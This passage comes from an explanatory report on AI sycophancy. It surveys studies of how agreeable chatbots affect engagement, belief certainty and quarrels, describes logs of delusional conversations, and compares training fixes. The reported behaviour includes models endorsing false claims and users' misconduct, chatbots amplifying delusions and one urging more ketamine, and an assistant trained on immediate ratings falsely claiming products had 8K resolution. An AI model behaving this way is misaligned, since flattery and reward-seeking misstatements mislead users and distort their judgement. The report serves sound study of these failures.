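Favourable ratings don't necessarily produce a model that behaves this way. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used one of Anthropic's reward models to select the best. The company had trained this reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Users' raw ratings would suggest a clear preference for disempowering replies, but selecting with the reward model neither raised nor lowered their share by much.

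### Four weeks with a warmer model

OpenAI admitted that it had relied on short-term feedback, which raises the possibility that users tire of what they first like. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested this with 2,028 UK adults, who talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

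The researchers varied how strongly the AI sought a relationship with users by joking, expressing emotion, talking about itself and showing interest in them. They did this with a steering vector, a pattern added to a neural network's internal activity to strengthen a trait, or subtracted to weaken it. They made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, ranging from cold and formal to intensely sociable, and randomly assigned participants to them.

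In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people found the relationship-seeking versions slightly less engaging than before and the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging. A developer who relied on first-session ratings would have overestimated the lasting advantage almost threefold. Participants found both types equally helpful throughout.

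Signs of attachment moved in the other direction. Over the month, participants reported more sadness when conversations ended, and the increase was faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Those versions also raised people's stated intention to seek AI companionship in future by about 6 points. Yet participants felt less understood by the AI as the weeks passed. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a gap between liking something and wanting it, a distinction from addiction research.

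For most participants, liking and wanting the AI changed in the same direction, with both rising in 45% and both falling in 18%. Another 23% wanted the AI more while liking it less, and the rest liked it more while wanting it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one extra person would come to want it more while liking it less. The average rise in sadness came mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect the experiment's end.

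Kirk and colleagues scheduled the sessions, so they couldn't measure whether people would have chosen to use one version more than another. Their closest measure of behaviour was whether participants spent extra time saying goodbye to the AI at the end when given the chance. Overall, 44% did, but the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions didn't differ significantly on average.

The steering vector changed warmth and intimacy, not agreement, though Ibrahim and colleagues found that training for warmth can also make models agree more. The experiment also gave half the participants a version that could draw on their previous conversations, which bears more directly on mirroring. Participants rated its memory at 84 out of 100, against 33 for the versions without memory, but they didn't find it more engaging or likeable. People found the relationship-seeking versions more personalised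 than the others, even without memory. Some users who say an assistant understands them may therefore be responding to its warmth.

The backlash against the GPT-4o update began within two days, too soon for users to have grown bored at the pace Kirk and colleagues measured. A simpler possibility is that most users mildly liked the update while a vocal minority found it unbearable. An A/B test that reports averages would hide this split.

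### Whether mirroring brings users back

Nobody has publicly shown that mirroring itself raises engagement. Chai's experiment showed that a company can optimise for retention, and the reporting on OpenAI suggests that a more sycophantic model can attract more daily visits. Neither compared an assistant that adopts each user's views with one that is equally warm, capable and familiar but keeps its own views.

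Warmth is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Models that agree more also tend to sound friendlier, and Kirk and colleagues produced signs of attachment by changing sociability alone. Novelty could also inflate the results of any short live test, because people try out a new personality before they tire of it. If the test ran for only a week or two, the higher daily return rates might not have lasted.

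Attachment can keep people coming back to an assistant after they stop liking what first attracted them. Someone who has talked to the same assistant about a divorce for six months has reasons to return that have little to do with whether it agreed with them yesterday. Frequent use can also lead to mirroring, rather than result from it, because people who visit often reveal more of their opinions and so give the assistant more to mirror.

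Self-selection affects any comparison between heavy and light users. In joint research with OpenAI, the MIT Media Lab found worse outcomes among people who used ChatGPT for longer each day and among those with a stronger tendency to become attached in relationships. The lab stresses that these are correlations. Lonely people may both use an assistant more and prefer one that agrees with them. Agreement and engagement would then be correlated even if agreement had no effect on how often people returned.

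A company could settle the question by randomly assigning users to one of three versions of an assistant, all with the same tone and memory. One would match users' opinions, another would praise everyone, and the third would do neither. The company would count voluntary visits over several months, including visits by people whose opinions the matching version had wrongly endorsed.

OpenAI already holds some relevant records. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company in June 2026 for documents on subjects including sycophancy and user retention. The results of the April 2025 A/B test would show how much more often people returned to the sycophantic version. Finding out why they returned would require testing that version's components separately.

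## What agreeing assistants do to users' beliefs

An assistant that agrees with its users may change how they think. Researchers have looked for changes in which side of a question people take, how certain they are, how they rate themselves and how they treat others. Any of these can change without the others. For example, if Ana thinks a lower speed limit made a road safer and an assistant tells her she is right, she may become much surer without changing sides. A study that recorded only which side she took would miss this effect.

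### How agreement passes for evidence

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show how this could happen to someone who makes no mistakes in reasoning. Their imaginary user tells an assistant her hypothesis, gets an example back, and revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule:

p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) · p(h | d₀)

Here h is any hypothesis she is considering, d₀ is what she had seen before and d₁ is the new example. The rule works if the assistant took d₁ from the world at large. A sycophantic assistant instead picks an example she would expect to see if her stated hypothesis were true. She doesn't know this, so she treats the example as independent evidence.

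Batista and Griffiths apply this to a game that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. The player sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to work out the rule behind them. In their version the rule is that all three numbers are even, but a player might well guess that they must also go up in twos.

Suppose, for illustration, that the numbers run from 2 to 20 and can repeat. Of the 1,000 possible sequences of three even numbers, only 8 go up in twos. A player thinks the narrow rule (even numbers going up in twos) is 60% likely and the broad rule (any even numbers) is 40% likely. She states the narrow rule, and the assistant shows her 8-10-12. That sequence had a 1 in 8 chance of appearing under the narrow rule and a 1 in 1,000 chance under the broad one, so her confidence in the narrow rule rises from 60% to 99.5%. If the assistant had really picked from all the even sequences, it would almost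 certainly have shown her one that doesn't go up in twos, such as 14-2-8, and she would have dropped the narrow rule.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that a population of such users learns nothing on average. Suppose many players start with the same beliefs as this one, and 60% of them state the narrow rule while 40% state the broad one. The first group becomes 99.5% sure of the narrow rule, which is false. Nearly everyone in the second group sees a sequence that rules it out. Almost every player is now close to certain one way or the other, but average confidence in the narrow rule is still exactly 60%.

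To test the theory, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play three rounds with GPT-5.1. In each round, players saw a sequence, stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The assistant's instructions differed between five groups.

| What the assistant did | Example for a player who guessed "goes up by 2" | Players who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Showed random even numbers | Unrelated to the guess | 29.5% |
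| Contradicted the guess | 2-8-14 | 14.1% |
| Praised the player's thinking | Left to the model | 11.8% |
| Confirmed the guess | 8-10-12 | 8.4% |
| Ran the game with no further guidance | Left to the model | 5.9% |

Confidence fell by 56.8 points between the first and third rounds among people who saw random even numbers, and by 20.6 points among those whose guesses the assistant contradicted. It rose by 9.5 points with the confirming assistant and by 5.4 with the unguided one. Most people in the random group never found the rule either, but they could tell that their first guess was wrong.

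The difference in discovery rates between the random and unguided groups is far too large to be chance, though Batista and Griffiths hadn't planned that comparison in advance. The confirming and contradicting groups didn't differ significantly in how many players found the rule, and the unguided group did worse than the contradicting group by a margin that was only just significant in a one-sided test. Contradiction may have helped so little because it could suggest a new wrong rule. The sequence 2-8-14, for example, rules out "goes up in twos" but fits "goes up in equal steps". More people in the random group left before giving a final confidence rating (16.1%, against 1.8% with the confirming assistant), and if those who left were the ones who were stuck, that group's discovery rate is somewhat too high.

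The unguided assistant's poor result may not be due to approval training. Batista and Griffiths mention that the model may have treated the player's stated guess as a request for matching examples, or may simply have continued the conversation consistently with what the player had said.

The game is also unusually favourable to the theory. Every example that fits the narrow rule also fits the broad one, so an assistant can support the narrow rule indefinitely with valid examples. But there are no true examples of muscle turning into fat, so to support a person's belief that it does, an assistant would have to say something false or mention only facts that seem to fit.

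### Spirals in a rational user

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model a longer conversation in which the chatbot can do either. Their user wants to know whether something is true, such as whether vaccines are safe, and begins at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. She voices an opinion, choosing each side with the probability she currently gives it.
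2. The chatbot looks at two facts, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. With probability π, the chatbot is sycophantic and gives whichever report will most strengthen the opinion she voiced, inventing one if necessary. Otherwise it truthfully reports one of the two facts, chosen at random.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot always chooses at random and tells the truth.

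Each report multiplies her odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If she hears twelve more reports for the false side than for the true one, she will be over 99% sure of a falsehood. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral if it happens within 100 rounds. With an impartial chatbot (π = 0), the chance of a spiral is below 1%. With an always sycophantic one, it is 50%, since the chatbot reinforces whichever opinion she happens to voice first.

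In simulations of 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy (π), spirals became more common as π rose. Even at π = 0.1, they were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot supports what the user said last, which makes her more likely to say it again, and the process repeats, even though the chatbot has no goal of persuading her of anything. A chatbot that invented reports at random, ignoring her opinion, also caused spirals, but fewer of them.

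Forbidding the chatbot to invent anything reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a truthful chatbot can still choose which fact to mention. Suppose the user voices the false opinion. An impartial chatbot would report a fact supporting it 40% of the time. A truthful but sycophantic one can do so whenever at least one of its two facts supports the opinion, which is 64% of the time. Most of the facts she hears then support the false opinion, even though all of them are true.

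Chandra and colleagues also tried warning the user. She knows how the chatbot chooses its reports, but has to work out from its answers how often it is sycophantic. Like the readers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model of slanted news, she allows for the slant but can still be misled. Spirals became much rarer, though they remained more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher levels, the sycophancy was so obvious that she soon stopped trusting the chatbot. Some risk remained when the two remedies were combined. An informed user was more vulnerable to a truthful sycophant than to one that made things up, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

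Chandra and colleagues cite several studies in which some participants who noticed sycophancy grew sceptical, while others accepted it or thought it desirable. One of these studies, *Invisible Saboteurs* by Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, found that sycophantic models mislead novices in problem-solving tasks. Like the modelled user, novices have little knowledge of their own to check the answers against.

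Chandra and colleagues overstate their case when they describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. The reasoner has no source of information except the chatbot and never leaves the conversation. Someone who is poor at judging probabilities but has a sensible person to talk to may be safer. How often simulated users spiral into false beliefs also depends on their initial beliefs, and those who are already fairly confident of the truth will do so less often.

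Their estimate that real models have a π of 50% to 70% is probably too high as well. It comes from tests by Fanous and colleagues, which found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases, according to Batista and Griffiths. But models abandoned a correct answer for an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases. Their model is best read as proof that agreement alone can cause a spiral, even when the user reasons correctly. We can't use it to estimate how many people this happens to.

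### Political certainty and self-image

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied beliefs that people already held. They ran three experiments with 3,285 participants in total, covering four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made participants' attitudes more extreme and more certain. The conversations also led participants to rate themselves as more intelligent and more empathetic, and made them more inclined to think themselves better than average.

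A chatbot can side with someone by giving only the facts that favour their view, or by telling them how right and perceptive they are. Rathje and colleagues separated the two and found that one-sided facts accounted for the increase in extremity and certainty, while validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* also reports the finding about enjoyment.

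If this is generally true, the behaviour users reward with a thumbs-up is mostly harmless to their political beliefs, and they may hardly notice the behaviour that changes those beliefs. A developer could then remove every compliment from an assistant and lose some approval without changing the assistant's effect on beliefs. In the speed-limit example, calling Ana's question perceptive would have little effect on her view of the limit, while leaving out the neighbouring towns would have much more, however dry the tone.

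Both Bayesian models are consistent with this, since their users become overconfident without any praise. The number game is also consistent with it, though only weakly. Players with the praising assistant, an idea Batista and Griffiths took from Rathje and colleagues, found the rule no less often than players with the unguided or confirming assistants.

When users' self-image improves, the assistant's compliments are the obvious likely explanation. Flattery would also raise the average self-rating, so an increase isn't specific evidence of mirroring.

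### Quarrels with other people

The experiments in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* come closest to measuring conduct. Cheng et al. first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do, and concluded that the models did so "49% more often than humans". The figure is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase.

The preprint of *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* gives the underlying figures for one of the three sets of prompts, general requests for advice. People endorsed the user's action in 39% of their answers. The models did so in 87% on average, with a range of 77% to 94%, so the gap is 48 points. The second set contained posts from a forum that had judged the writer to be at fault. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases, and the human figure is zero because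 Cheng et al. chose only posts with that verdict. The third set contained statements about harmful, dishonest or irresponsible actions, and the models endorsed 47% of them. The published 49% appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47.

The percentages for general advice and for harmful actions count only answers that explicitly endorsed or rejected what the user had done, and most answers did neither. On general advice, GPT-4o endorsed the user's action in 577 answers and rejected it in 55, an endorsement rate of 91%. Out of all its answers, nearly 3,000, it explicitly endorsed users in 19%, against 12% for people. Two of the smaller models endorsed users no more often than people did on this measure. The general finding holds under other ways of counting, including one that adds implicit endorsements, but the size of the gap between models and people depends heavily on the method.

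The choice of human comparison group is also open to dispute. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, Meng (2026) accepted that the experiments establish a causal effect on users but questioned their method. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes the main objection, that highly rated online comments and expert answers may not reflect how people treat each other in ordinary life, where they also flatter one another. Meng added that a less sycophantic assistant might seem less empathetic and be harder to use.

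Cheng et al. replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right comparison depends on the assistant's role, and that users often expect one assistant to be an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider all at once. They had chosen to compare the models with outsiders who had no stake in the quarrel, and paid crowdworkers gave similar results. They agreed that it is an open question whether a user's friends would have sided with them as often as the models did. Meng's objection is a good argument against calling the models excessively agreeable compared with people in general, but it doesn't affect the experiments on users, which compared one assistant with another.

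Cheng et al. ran three experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, and preregistered all three. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum, as the person the forum had blamed. They read a reply that either took that person's side or blamed them. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

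Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower these ratings were when the assistant took their side.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
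| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they already had firm views about what had happened. Even so, one point on a seven-point scale is a large effect for a single conversation. When the assistant took their side, participants also trusted it 6% to 9% more, depending on the kind of trust and the experiment, and in the first and third experiments they said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

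Willingness to apologise is only an intention. Cheng et al. came a little closer to measuring behaviour by having participants in the imagined quarrels write a message to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those the assistant had blamed apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose side it had taken. Nobody sent the messages, and no experiment followed participants to see whether they made up with anyone.

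People who believed the advice came from an AI trusted it less but were influenced by it just as much. Those who thought the adviser was objective were influenced more. Cheng et al. also noticed that replies siding with the user mentioned the other person's point of view less often. This resembles the one-sided facts in the political experiments, and suggests that an assistant could help just by describing how the quarrel might look to the other person.

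All three experiments compared an assistant that always took the user's side with one that always blamed the user. Neither behaved as a good adviser would. The difference in their effects could arise because agreement made people more self-righteous, criticism made them less so, or both. Cheng et al. tried neutral replies, but found that participants often took them as approval.

There is some independent reason to think the user was at fault in the imagined quarrels, but not in the live conversations, because Cheng et al. deliberately recruited people with ambiguous conflicts for those. Some of them may have been in the right, and the critical assistant would then have talked them into an apology they didn't owe. "Distorted judgment" is therefore too strong a description of the third experiment. The experiment does show that an assistant's verdict affects how people judge their own quarrels.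 GPT-4o and GPT-5, answering the same conversations without special instructions, endorsed users at rates much closer to those of the assistant that took their side.

### Opinions that stayed where they were

Two experiments described earlier give less cause for concern. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, sycophantic assistants changed people's minds about as often as one that prioritised accuracy. Eder and colleagues found that people's views shifted more after they talked to an assistant that disagreed with them.

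This is the expected result for the direction of belief, because an assistant that agrees with people gives them no reason to change sides. One that disagrees usually tells them something they hadn't considered, though it can also move them away from the truth. The size of a shift in opinion is therefore poor evidence of whether an assistant is harmful or safe.

The results on certainty are mixed. Rathje and colleagues found that agreement made users more certain, as did the confirming assistant in the number game. But Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between assistants in the average change in confidence. Their experiment was much smaller than Rathje and colleagues', so it could have missed a modest effect. A more important reason may be that Naveed and Fain's instructions didn't tell the sycophantic assistants to leave out inconvenient facts, and such omissions increased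 certainty in the political experiments. An assistant that agrees warmly and then lists the arguments on both sides might leave certainty unchanged.

This reconciliation fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly. A suitable experiment would vary an assistant's tone and choice of facts separately, on questions with known answers, and measure whether people became more certain when they were wrong than when they were right. That comparison matters because becoming surer of something true, on good evidence, is not harmful.

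### Delusional conversations

Newspapers have reported cases far more serious than overconfidence about a number game. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family. He came to suspect the chatbot was telling him what he wanted to hear, but the delusion continued.

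For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the chatbot conversations of 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or whose families said so. Many came through a support group, and some had already appeared in the press. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 kinds of behaviour and used a language model to check every message for them. On a sample of messages, the model's labels matched the majority label from human labellers 77.9% of the time.

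Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Some believed they had discovered faster-than-light travel, and others believed the chatbot was conscious. The chatbot gave grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of its messages, and described itself as having feelings or consciousness in 21.2%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do so itself within the next three messages. That looks like mirroring, although the chatbot may have raised the subject earlier.

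Moore and colleagues report in one part of their paper that more than 70% of chatbot messages show some sign of sycophancy, and in another that more than 80% do. Both figures include messages that merely summarised what the user had said to show understanding, which a good therapist also does. These make up 36.3% of the chatbot's messages. The figure for grand significance is more informative, because it is rarely warranted to tell users that their ideas will change history.

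It isn't possible to tell from these logs whether sycophancy caused the delusions. Moore and colleagues recruited people because they had been harmed, and left out logs without signs of delusion. The study had no comparison group of people who used the same chatbots just as heavily and stayed well. If the chatbots praised those people equally often, praise alone wouldn't explain why these 19 became deluded. Even if the chatbots praised them less, the reason could be that the deluded users' grand ideas prompted the extra praise.

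It is also unclear from the logs whether the chatbots led users into delusions or followed them. A person developing a delusion for other reasons may talk about it to a chatbot for hours, producing a log full of agreement that came after the belief. Illness, drugs or lack of sleep may have contributed, but Moore and colleagues had no diagnoses or medical outcomes, and only four participants gave any information about themselves. The same problem affects their finding that conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Such messages might prolong a conversation, or people who are already attached to a chatbot might both write them and keep talking.

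Counting cases can't show whether chatbots cause psychosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some of them would have had these symptoms without ChatGPT, and the estimate doesn't show how many. Au Yeung and colleagues are inclined to blame sycophancy combined with humanlike design, but they prefer the term "AI-associated psychosis" to "AI psychosis" because nobody has established a causal link. A chatbot might also trigger or prolong an illness in someone who was already vulnerable, as other kinds of stress can.

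Researchers can't randomly assign people to an assistant that might make them delusional, but they can test how assistants respond to simulated users. Au Yeung and colleagues ran such a test, based on cases reported in the press. Every model reinforced the simulated user's delusions to some extent, and on average the models offered help or a safety warning in only about 40% of the turns that called for one. Larger models were no better at resisting delusions than smaller ones. So assistants do supply the kind of reinforcement that the theory of spirals requires, at least in simulation. The evidence for its effect on people who are becoming ill is still mostly case reports and newspaper stories.

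## Training signals that could reward appropriate disagreement

To reward disagreement only when it is warranted, a developer first needs a standard for deciding when that is. Lowering the reward for every agreement, regardless of the user, could make an assistant less agreeable, but it would also teach the assistant to argue with people who are right.

### When disagreement is due

One standard for rewarding disagreement is whether the user's claim is valid, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues check before judging a reply. They call a claim contested if substantial evidence or expert opinion supports both sides. They label claims that rest on faith, values or a moral framework separately, because no evidence could settle them. This keeps a grader from marking a moral opinion as false, but it gives little guidance on how warmly an assistant should endorse one.

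A user's opinion can also be evidence. If Ana were a traffic engineer who had studied the road for years, an assistant could reasonably become more confident that the new speed limit had worked if she said it had. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to separate this kind of reasonable shift from sycophancy.

Atwell and colleagues ask a model for the probability of the same claim, given the same evidence, in three prompts. The first mentions nobody's opinion, the second says that a named third person believes the claim, and in the third the user says "I believe" it. The third person and the user hold the same opinion, so the researchers count any extra shift towards the user as sycophantic. Suppose a model puts the chance that a speed limit worked at 70% when a third person, Emma, believes it did, and at 85% when the user, Ana, says she believes it did. The extra shift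 is 0.89 in log-odds.

Atwell and colleagues ran this test on predictions of how conversations would end and on judgements of what is moral or culturally acceptable. All six models shifted further towards the user than towards the third person. GPT-4o mini shifted by 0.40 when the user expressed a belief, but only 0.08 of that was specific to the user. A test that only added the user's opinion to the prompt would have counted the whole shift as sycophancy. The 0.08 figure may be too low, though, because mentioning only the third person's opinion can hint at what the user thinks.

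They also check whether a model's answers fit together. The model states how likely the claim was before the evidence, and how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true or false. If it started at 50%, and thought that a fall in crashes had a 60% chance of happening if the limit worked and a 30% chance if it didn't, Bayes' rule gives

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 67%

A model that answers 85% has moved too far by its own estimates, and we can tell this without knowing whether the limit really worked. The method can therefore be used on moral questions with no agreed answer. But it tests only for consistency, so a model with absurd starting estimates can pass. Sycophancy also improved the scores of some models that normally respond too weakly to evidence, because the user's opinion happened to push them in the right direction.

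Another standard is that an assistant should reach the same verdict whichever side the user is on. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler et al., 2026) tests this by describing a quarrel to a model twice, once in the words of the person asking for advice and once neutrally, in the third person. Each pair scores 1 if the model blames the asker more in the neutral version, 0 if it blames the asker less, and ½ if the verdict is the same. An average of 0.5 means the model doesn't lean towards the user. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, and Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56.

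A model can pass this test and still tell both people in a quarrel that they did nothing wrong. GPT-4o did so in about a third of the *ELEPHANT* pairs, even when the stories were in the third person. *ELEPHANT* applies the same standard more strictly by giving the model each person's account.

Neither version requires agreement about who was at fault, which is useful because people often disagree. Even for posts where both the forum and a model had blamed the asker, Isley and colleagues' participants thought 27% of the time that the asker was not in the wrong. On questions of value, an assistant can meet the standard by giving Ana and Ben either the same opinion or the same list of considerations. A developer still has to choose between these, but either would rule out mirroring.

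### Engaging with a view without deferring to it

A penalty can also target the wrong feature of a reply. Social psychologists use the term "conversational receptiveness" for language that shows willingness to engage with an opposing view, for example by acknowledging it, hedging one's own claims and pointing out common ground. A speaker can be receptive and still disagree. If a user likes a bad poem, an assistant can say that it understands the poem's appeal but thinks it has serious flaws.

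Isley and colleagues found that common measures of social sycophancy rise with receptive language. They scored replies to people whom forum users had blamed for validation, indirectness, acceptance of the user's framing and positive tone. Among replies that told the user they were in the wrong, those with higher sycophancy scores were more receptive (a correlation of 0.64). When a language model rewrote human replies to be more receptive, the sycophancy scores rose sharply, although the verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases. Training an assistant to lower these scores could therefore make it blunter without making its verdicts more independent.

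People seem to value receptiveness. In a preregistered experiment by Isley and colleagues, 200 participants compared original replies with receptive rewrites that still blamed the asker. They rated rewrites of human replies 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale, and rewrites of AI replies, which were already fairly receptive, 0.13 points higher. Participants who agreed that the asker was to blame also preferred the rewrites of human replies. This suggests that Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first assistant lost some approval because it was brisk. But Isley and colleagues' participants were reading about somebody else's quarrel, and people may appreciate tactful criticism less when they are the ones being criticised.

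Simply asking Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash to be receptive also made them begin to favour the user. Their deference scores rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and from 0.49 to 0.54, respectively. Isley and colleagues then had each model write its answer first and revise the wording afterwards without changing its judgement. The replies became much more receptive, and the deference scores were 0.48 and 0.50. The researchers changed only the instructions, not the training, but a developer could use the same procedure to write training examples.

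### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops approval training from increasing agreement with false claims. They replace the reward r with

r − λA

where A is 1 if the response endorses the user's false claim and 0 if it doesn't. Let p be the base policy's rate of endorsement, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of e^(βr) over its endorsements and its corrections. After training, endorsements have a total weight of p · m₁ · e^(−βλ), and corrections have a weight of (1 − p) · m₀. The rate of endorsement stays at p if m₁ · e^(−βλ) = m₀, which gives

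λ* = (1/β) · ln(m₁ / m₀)

If this is negative, training already favours correction and λ* is zero.

In the earlier example, the base policy endorsed a false claim 40% of the time, and training at β = 1 raised that to 64% because endorsements earned one extra unit of reward. Since m₁ is e times m₀, λ* = 1. With this penalty, the weight of endorsements becomes 0.4 × 2.72 × e^(−1) = 0.4, against 0.6 for corrections, and the rate returns to 40%. A penalty of 0.5 would leave the rate at 52%, and a penalty of 2 would lower it to 20%.

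Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that endorse the claim no more often than the base policy, the one trained with λ* is closest to what ordinary RLHF would produce. The assistant can therefore keep most of what it learned from approval, such as clarity. But λ* only cancels the increase in endorsement caused by approval training. If the base policy endorsed a falsehood 40% of the time, the assistant would still need improvement.

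The penalty applies only to prompts in which the user's claim is false, so someone has to identify those prompts. Suppose an assistant initially agrees with a correct user 90% of the time and agreement earns one extra unit of reward. If the developer mistakenly applied a penalty of 2 to that prompt, agreement would fall to 77%. Calculating λ* for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues derive a single penalty that keeps the average rate of agreement with false claims from rising. With this penalty, an assistant could still endorse some falsehoods more often if it endorsed others less often.

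The developer also needs a reliable detector of agreement. An assistant can agree by leaving out contrary facts, and training may teach it to agree in whatever ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their penalty in training.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that gives each response a sycophancy score based on a reward model's internal activity. They subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. A probe trained only on opinion questions penalised all agreement, even with the statement that the earth is round. They therefore added questions with known answers and labelled agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong.

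For the test, a language model commented on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and the reward was used to select the best of up to 32 comments. With UltraRM, an open reward model, selecting from more comments made the feedback follow the user's opinion more closely. With the penalty, the feedback followed the opinion less. The test measures mirroring directly because it compares users with opposite views, but it used the reward only to select comments, not to train the model. Some of the probe's training examples were also comments on poems. A second reward model, Starling-RM, reduced sycophancy even without the penalty.

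Removing one fault from a reward can make another worse. An assistant penalised for long answers, for example, can shorten them by leaving out hedges, which makes it sound more certain. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with such a penalty. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model also expressed more confidence in its answers, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty neither raised confidence nor lowered accuracy.

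Lamparth and colleagues haven't shown that an agreement penalty would backfire in this way, but they do show that sycophancy is connected with other features of a response. Across eight models, replies that endorsed the person asking for advice were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. They also prove that a developer can't tell from scores on a fixed set of responses whether a correction has worked or has instead moved the problem elsewhere or gone too far. The developer has to examine what the model writes after optimisation, and check its length, confidence and sycophancy together. They reviewed 30 published methods and found none for which researchers had reported enough evidence to rule out these failures.

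### Changing the raters or the data

A developer could keep the same reward formula but collect better judgements. If the author-coupling conjecture is right, having people rate replies to other people's questions would reduce mirroring, though the assistant might then learn opinions that the raters share.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters and sampling a wider range of views. The datasets they audited suggest that who rates the replies could matter a lot. As the stakes rose from low to high, raters' preference for agreeable replies grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 among HH-RLHF's crowdworkers. On contested moral claims, the preference was 19.6 points in Chatbot Arena but only 3.3 among Community Alignment's annotators from five countries. The projects also differed in their questions and instructions, so these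 comparisons don't show that a more representative group would rate the same replies differently.

Expert raters should help most with difficult factual questions, because a doctor or an engineer would recognise more of the hard misconceptions that misled Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers. But experts are expensive, and nobody is an obvious expert on a quarrel between flatmates. Experts also share the blind spots of their profession, and a model trained on their ratings could learn them.

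Bhattacharjee and colleagues also propose auditing preference data and reweighting it so that correction counts enough where it is needed. Suppose users are right in 80% of the comparisons, and raters choose the agreeing reply 70% of the time when the user is right and 40% when the user is wrong. A reward model that can't distinguish the two cases will learn that agreement wins 64% of the time. If the developer reweights the data so that users are right in only half the comparisons, the figure falls to 55%.

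At one third, it would be 50%, and the reward model would no longer favour agreement. Rebalancing can remove a general bias towards agreement, but appropriate disagreement also requires a reward model that can identify which users are making false claims.

### Rating the advice after its consequences

A user who rates advice as soon as they receive it has to guess how well it will turn out, and the assistant can influence that guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reduces this influence by showing raters a simulated outcome before they rate. In the paper's main experiment, an assistant helps customers choose among three products whose features only the assistant can see. A language model plays the customer, decides what to buy, learns whether the product meets the customer's requirement, and then judges the advice.

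The simulation doesn't depend on what the assistant said about the products, so exaggeration can't improve the outcome the rater sees. Liang and colleagues scored each decision as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product failed the requirement. If the product met the requirement, the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid.

When an assistant was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while this score fell below zero. In one example, that assistant falsely said that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the assistant trained on delayed ratings correctly said that none did.

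They then had 200 people use assistants trained in these two ways.

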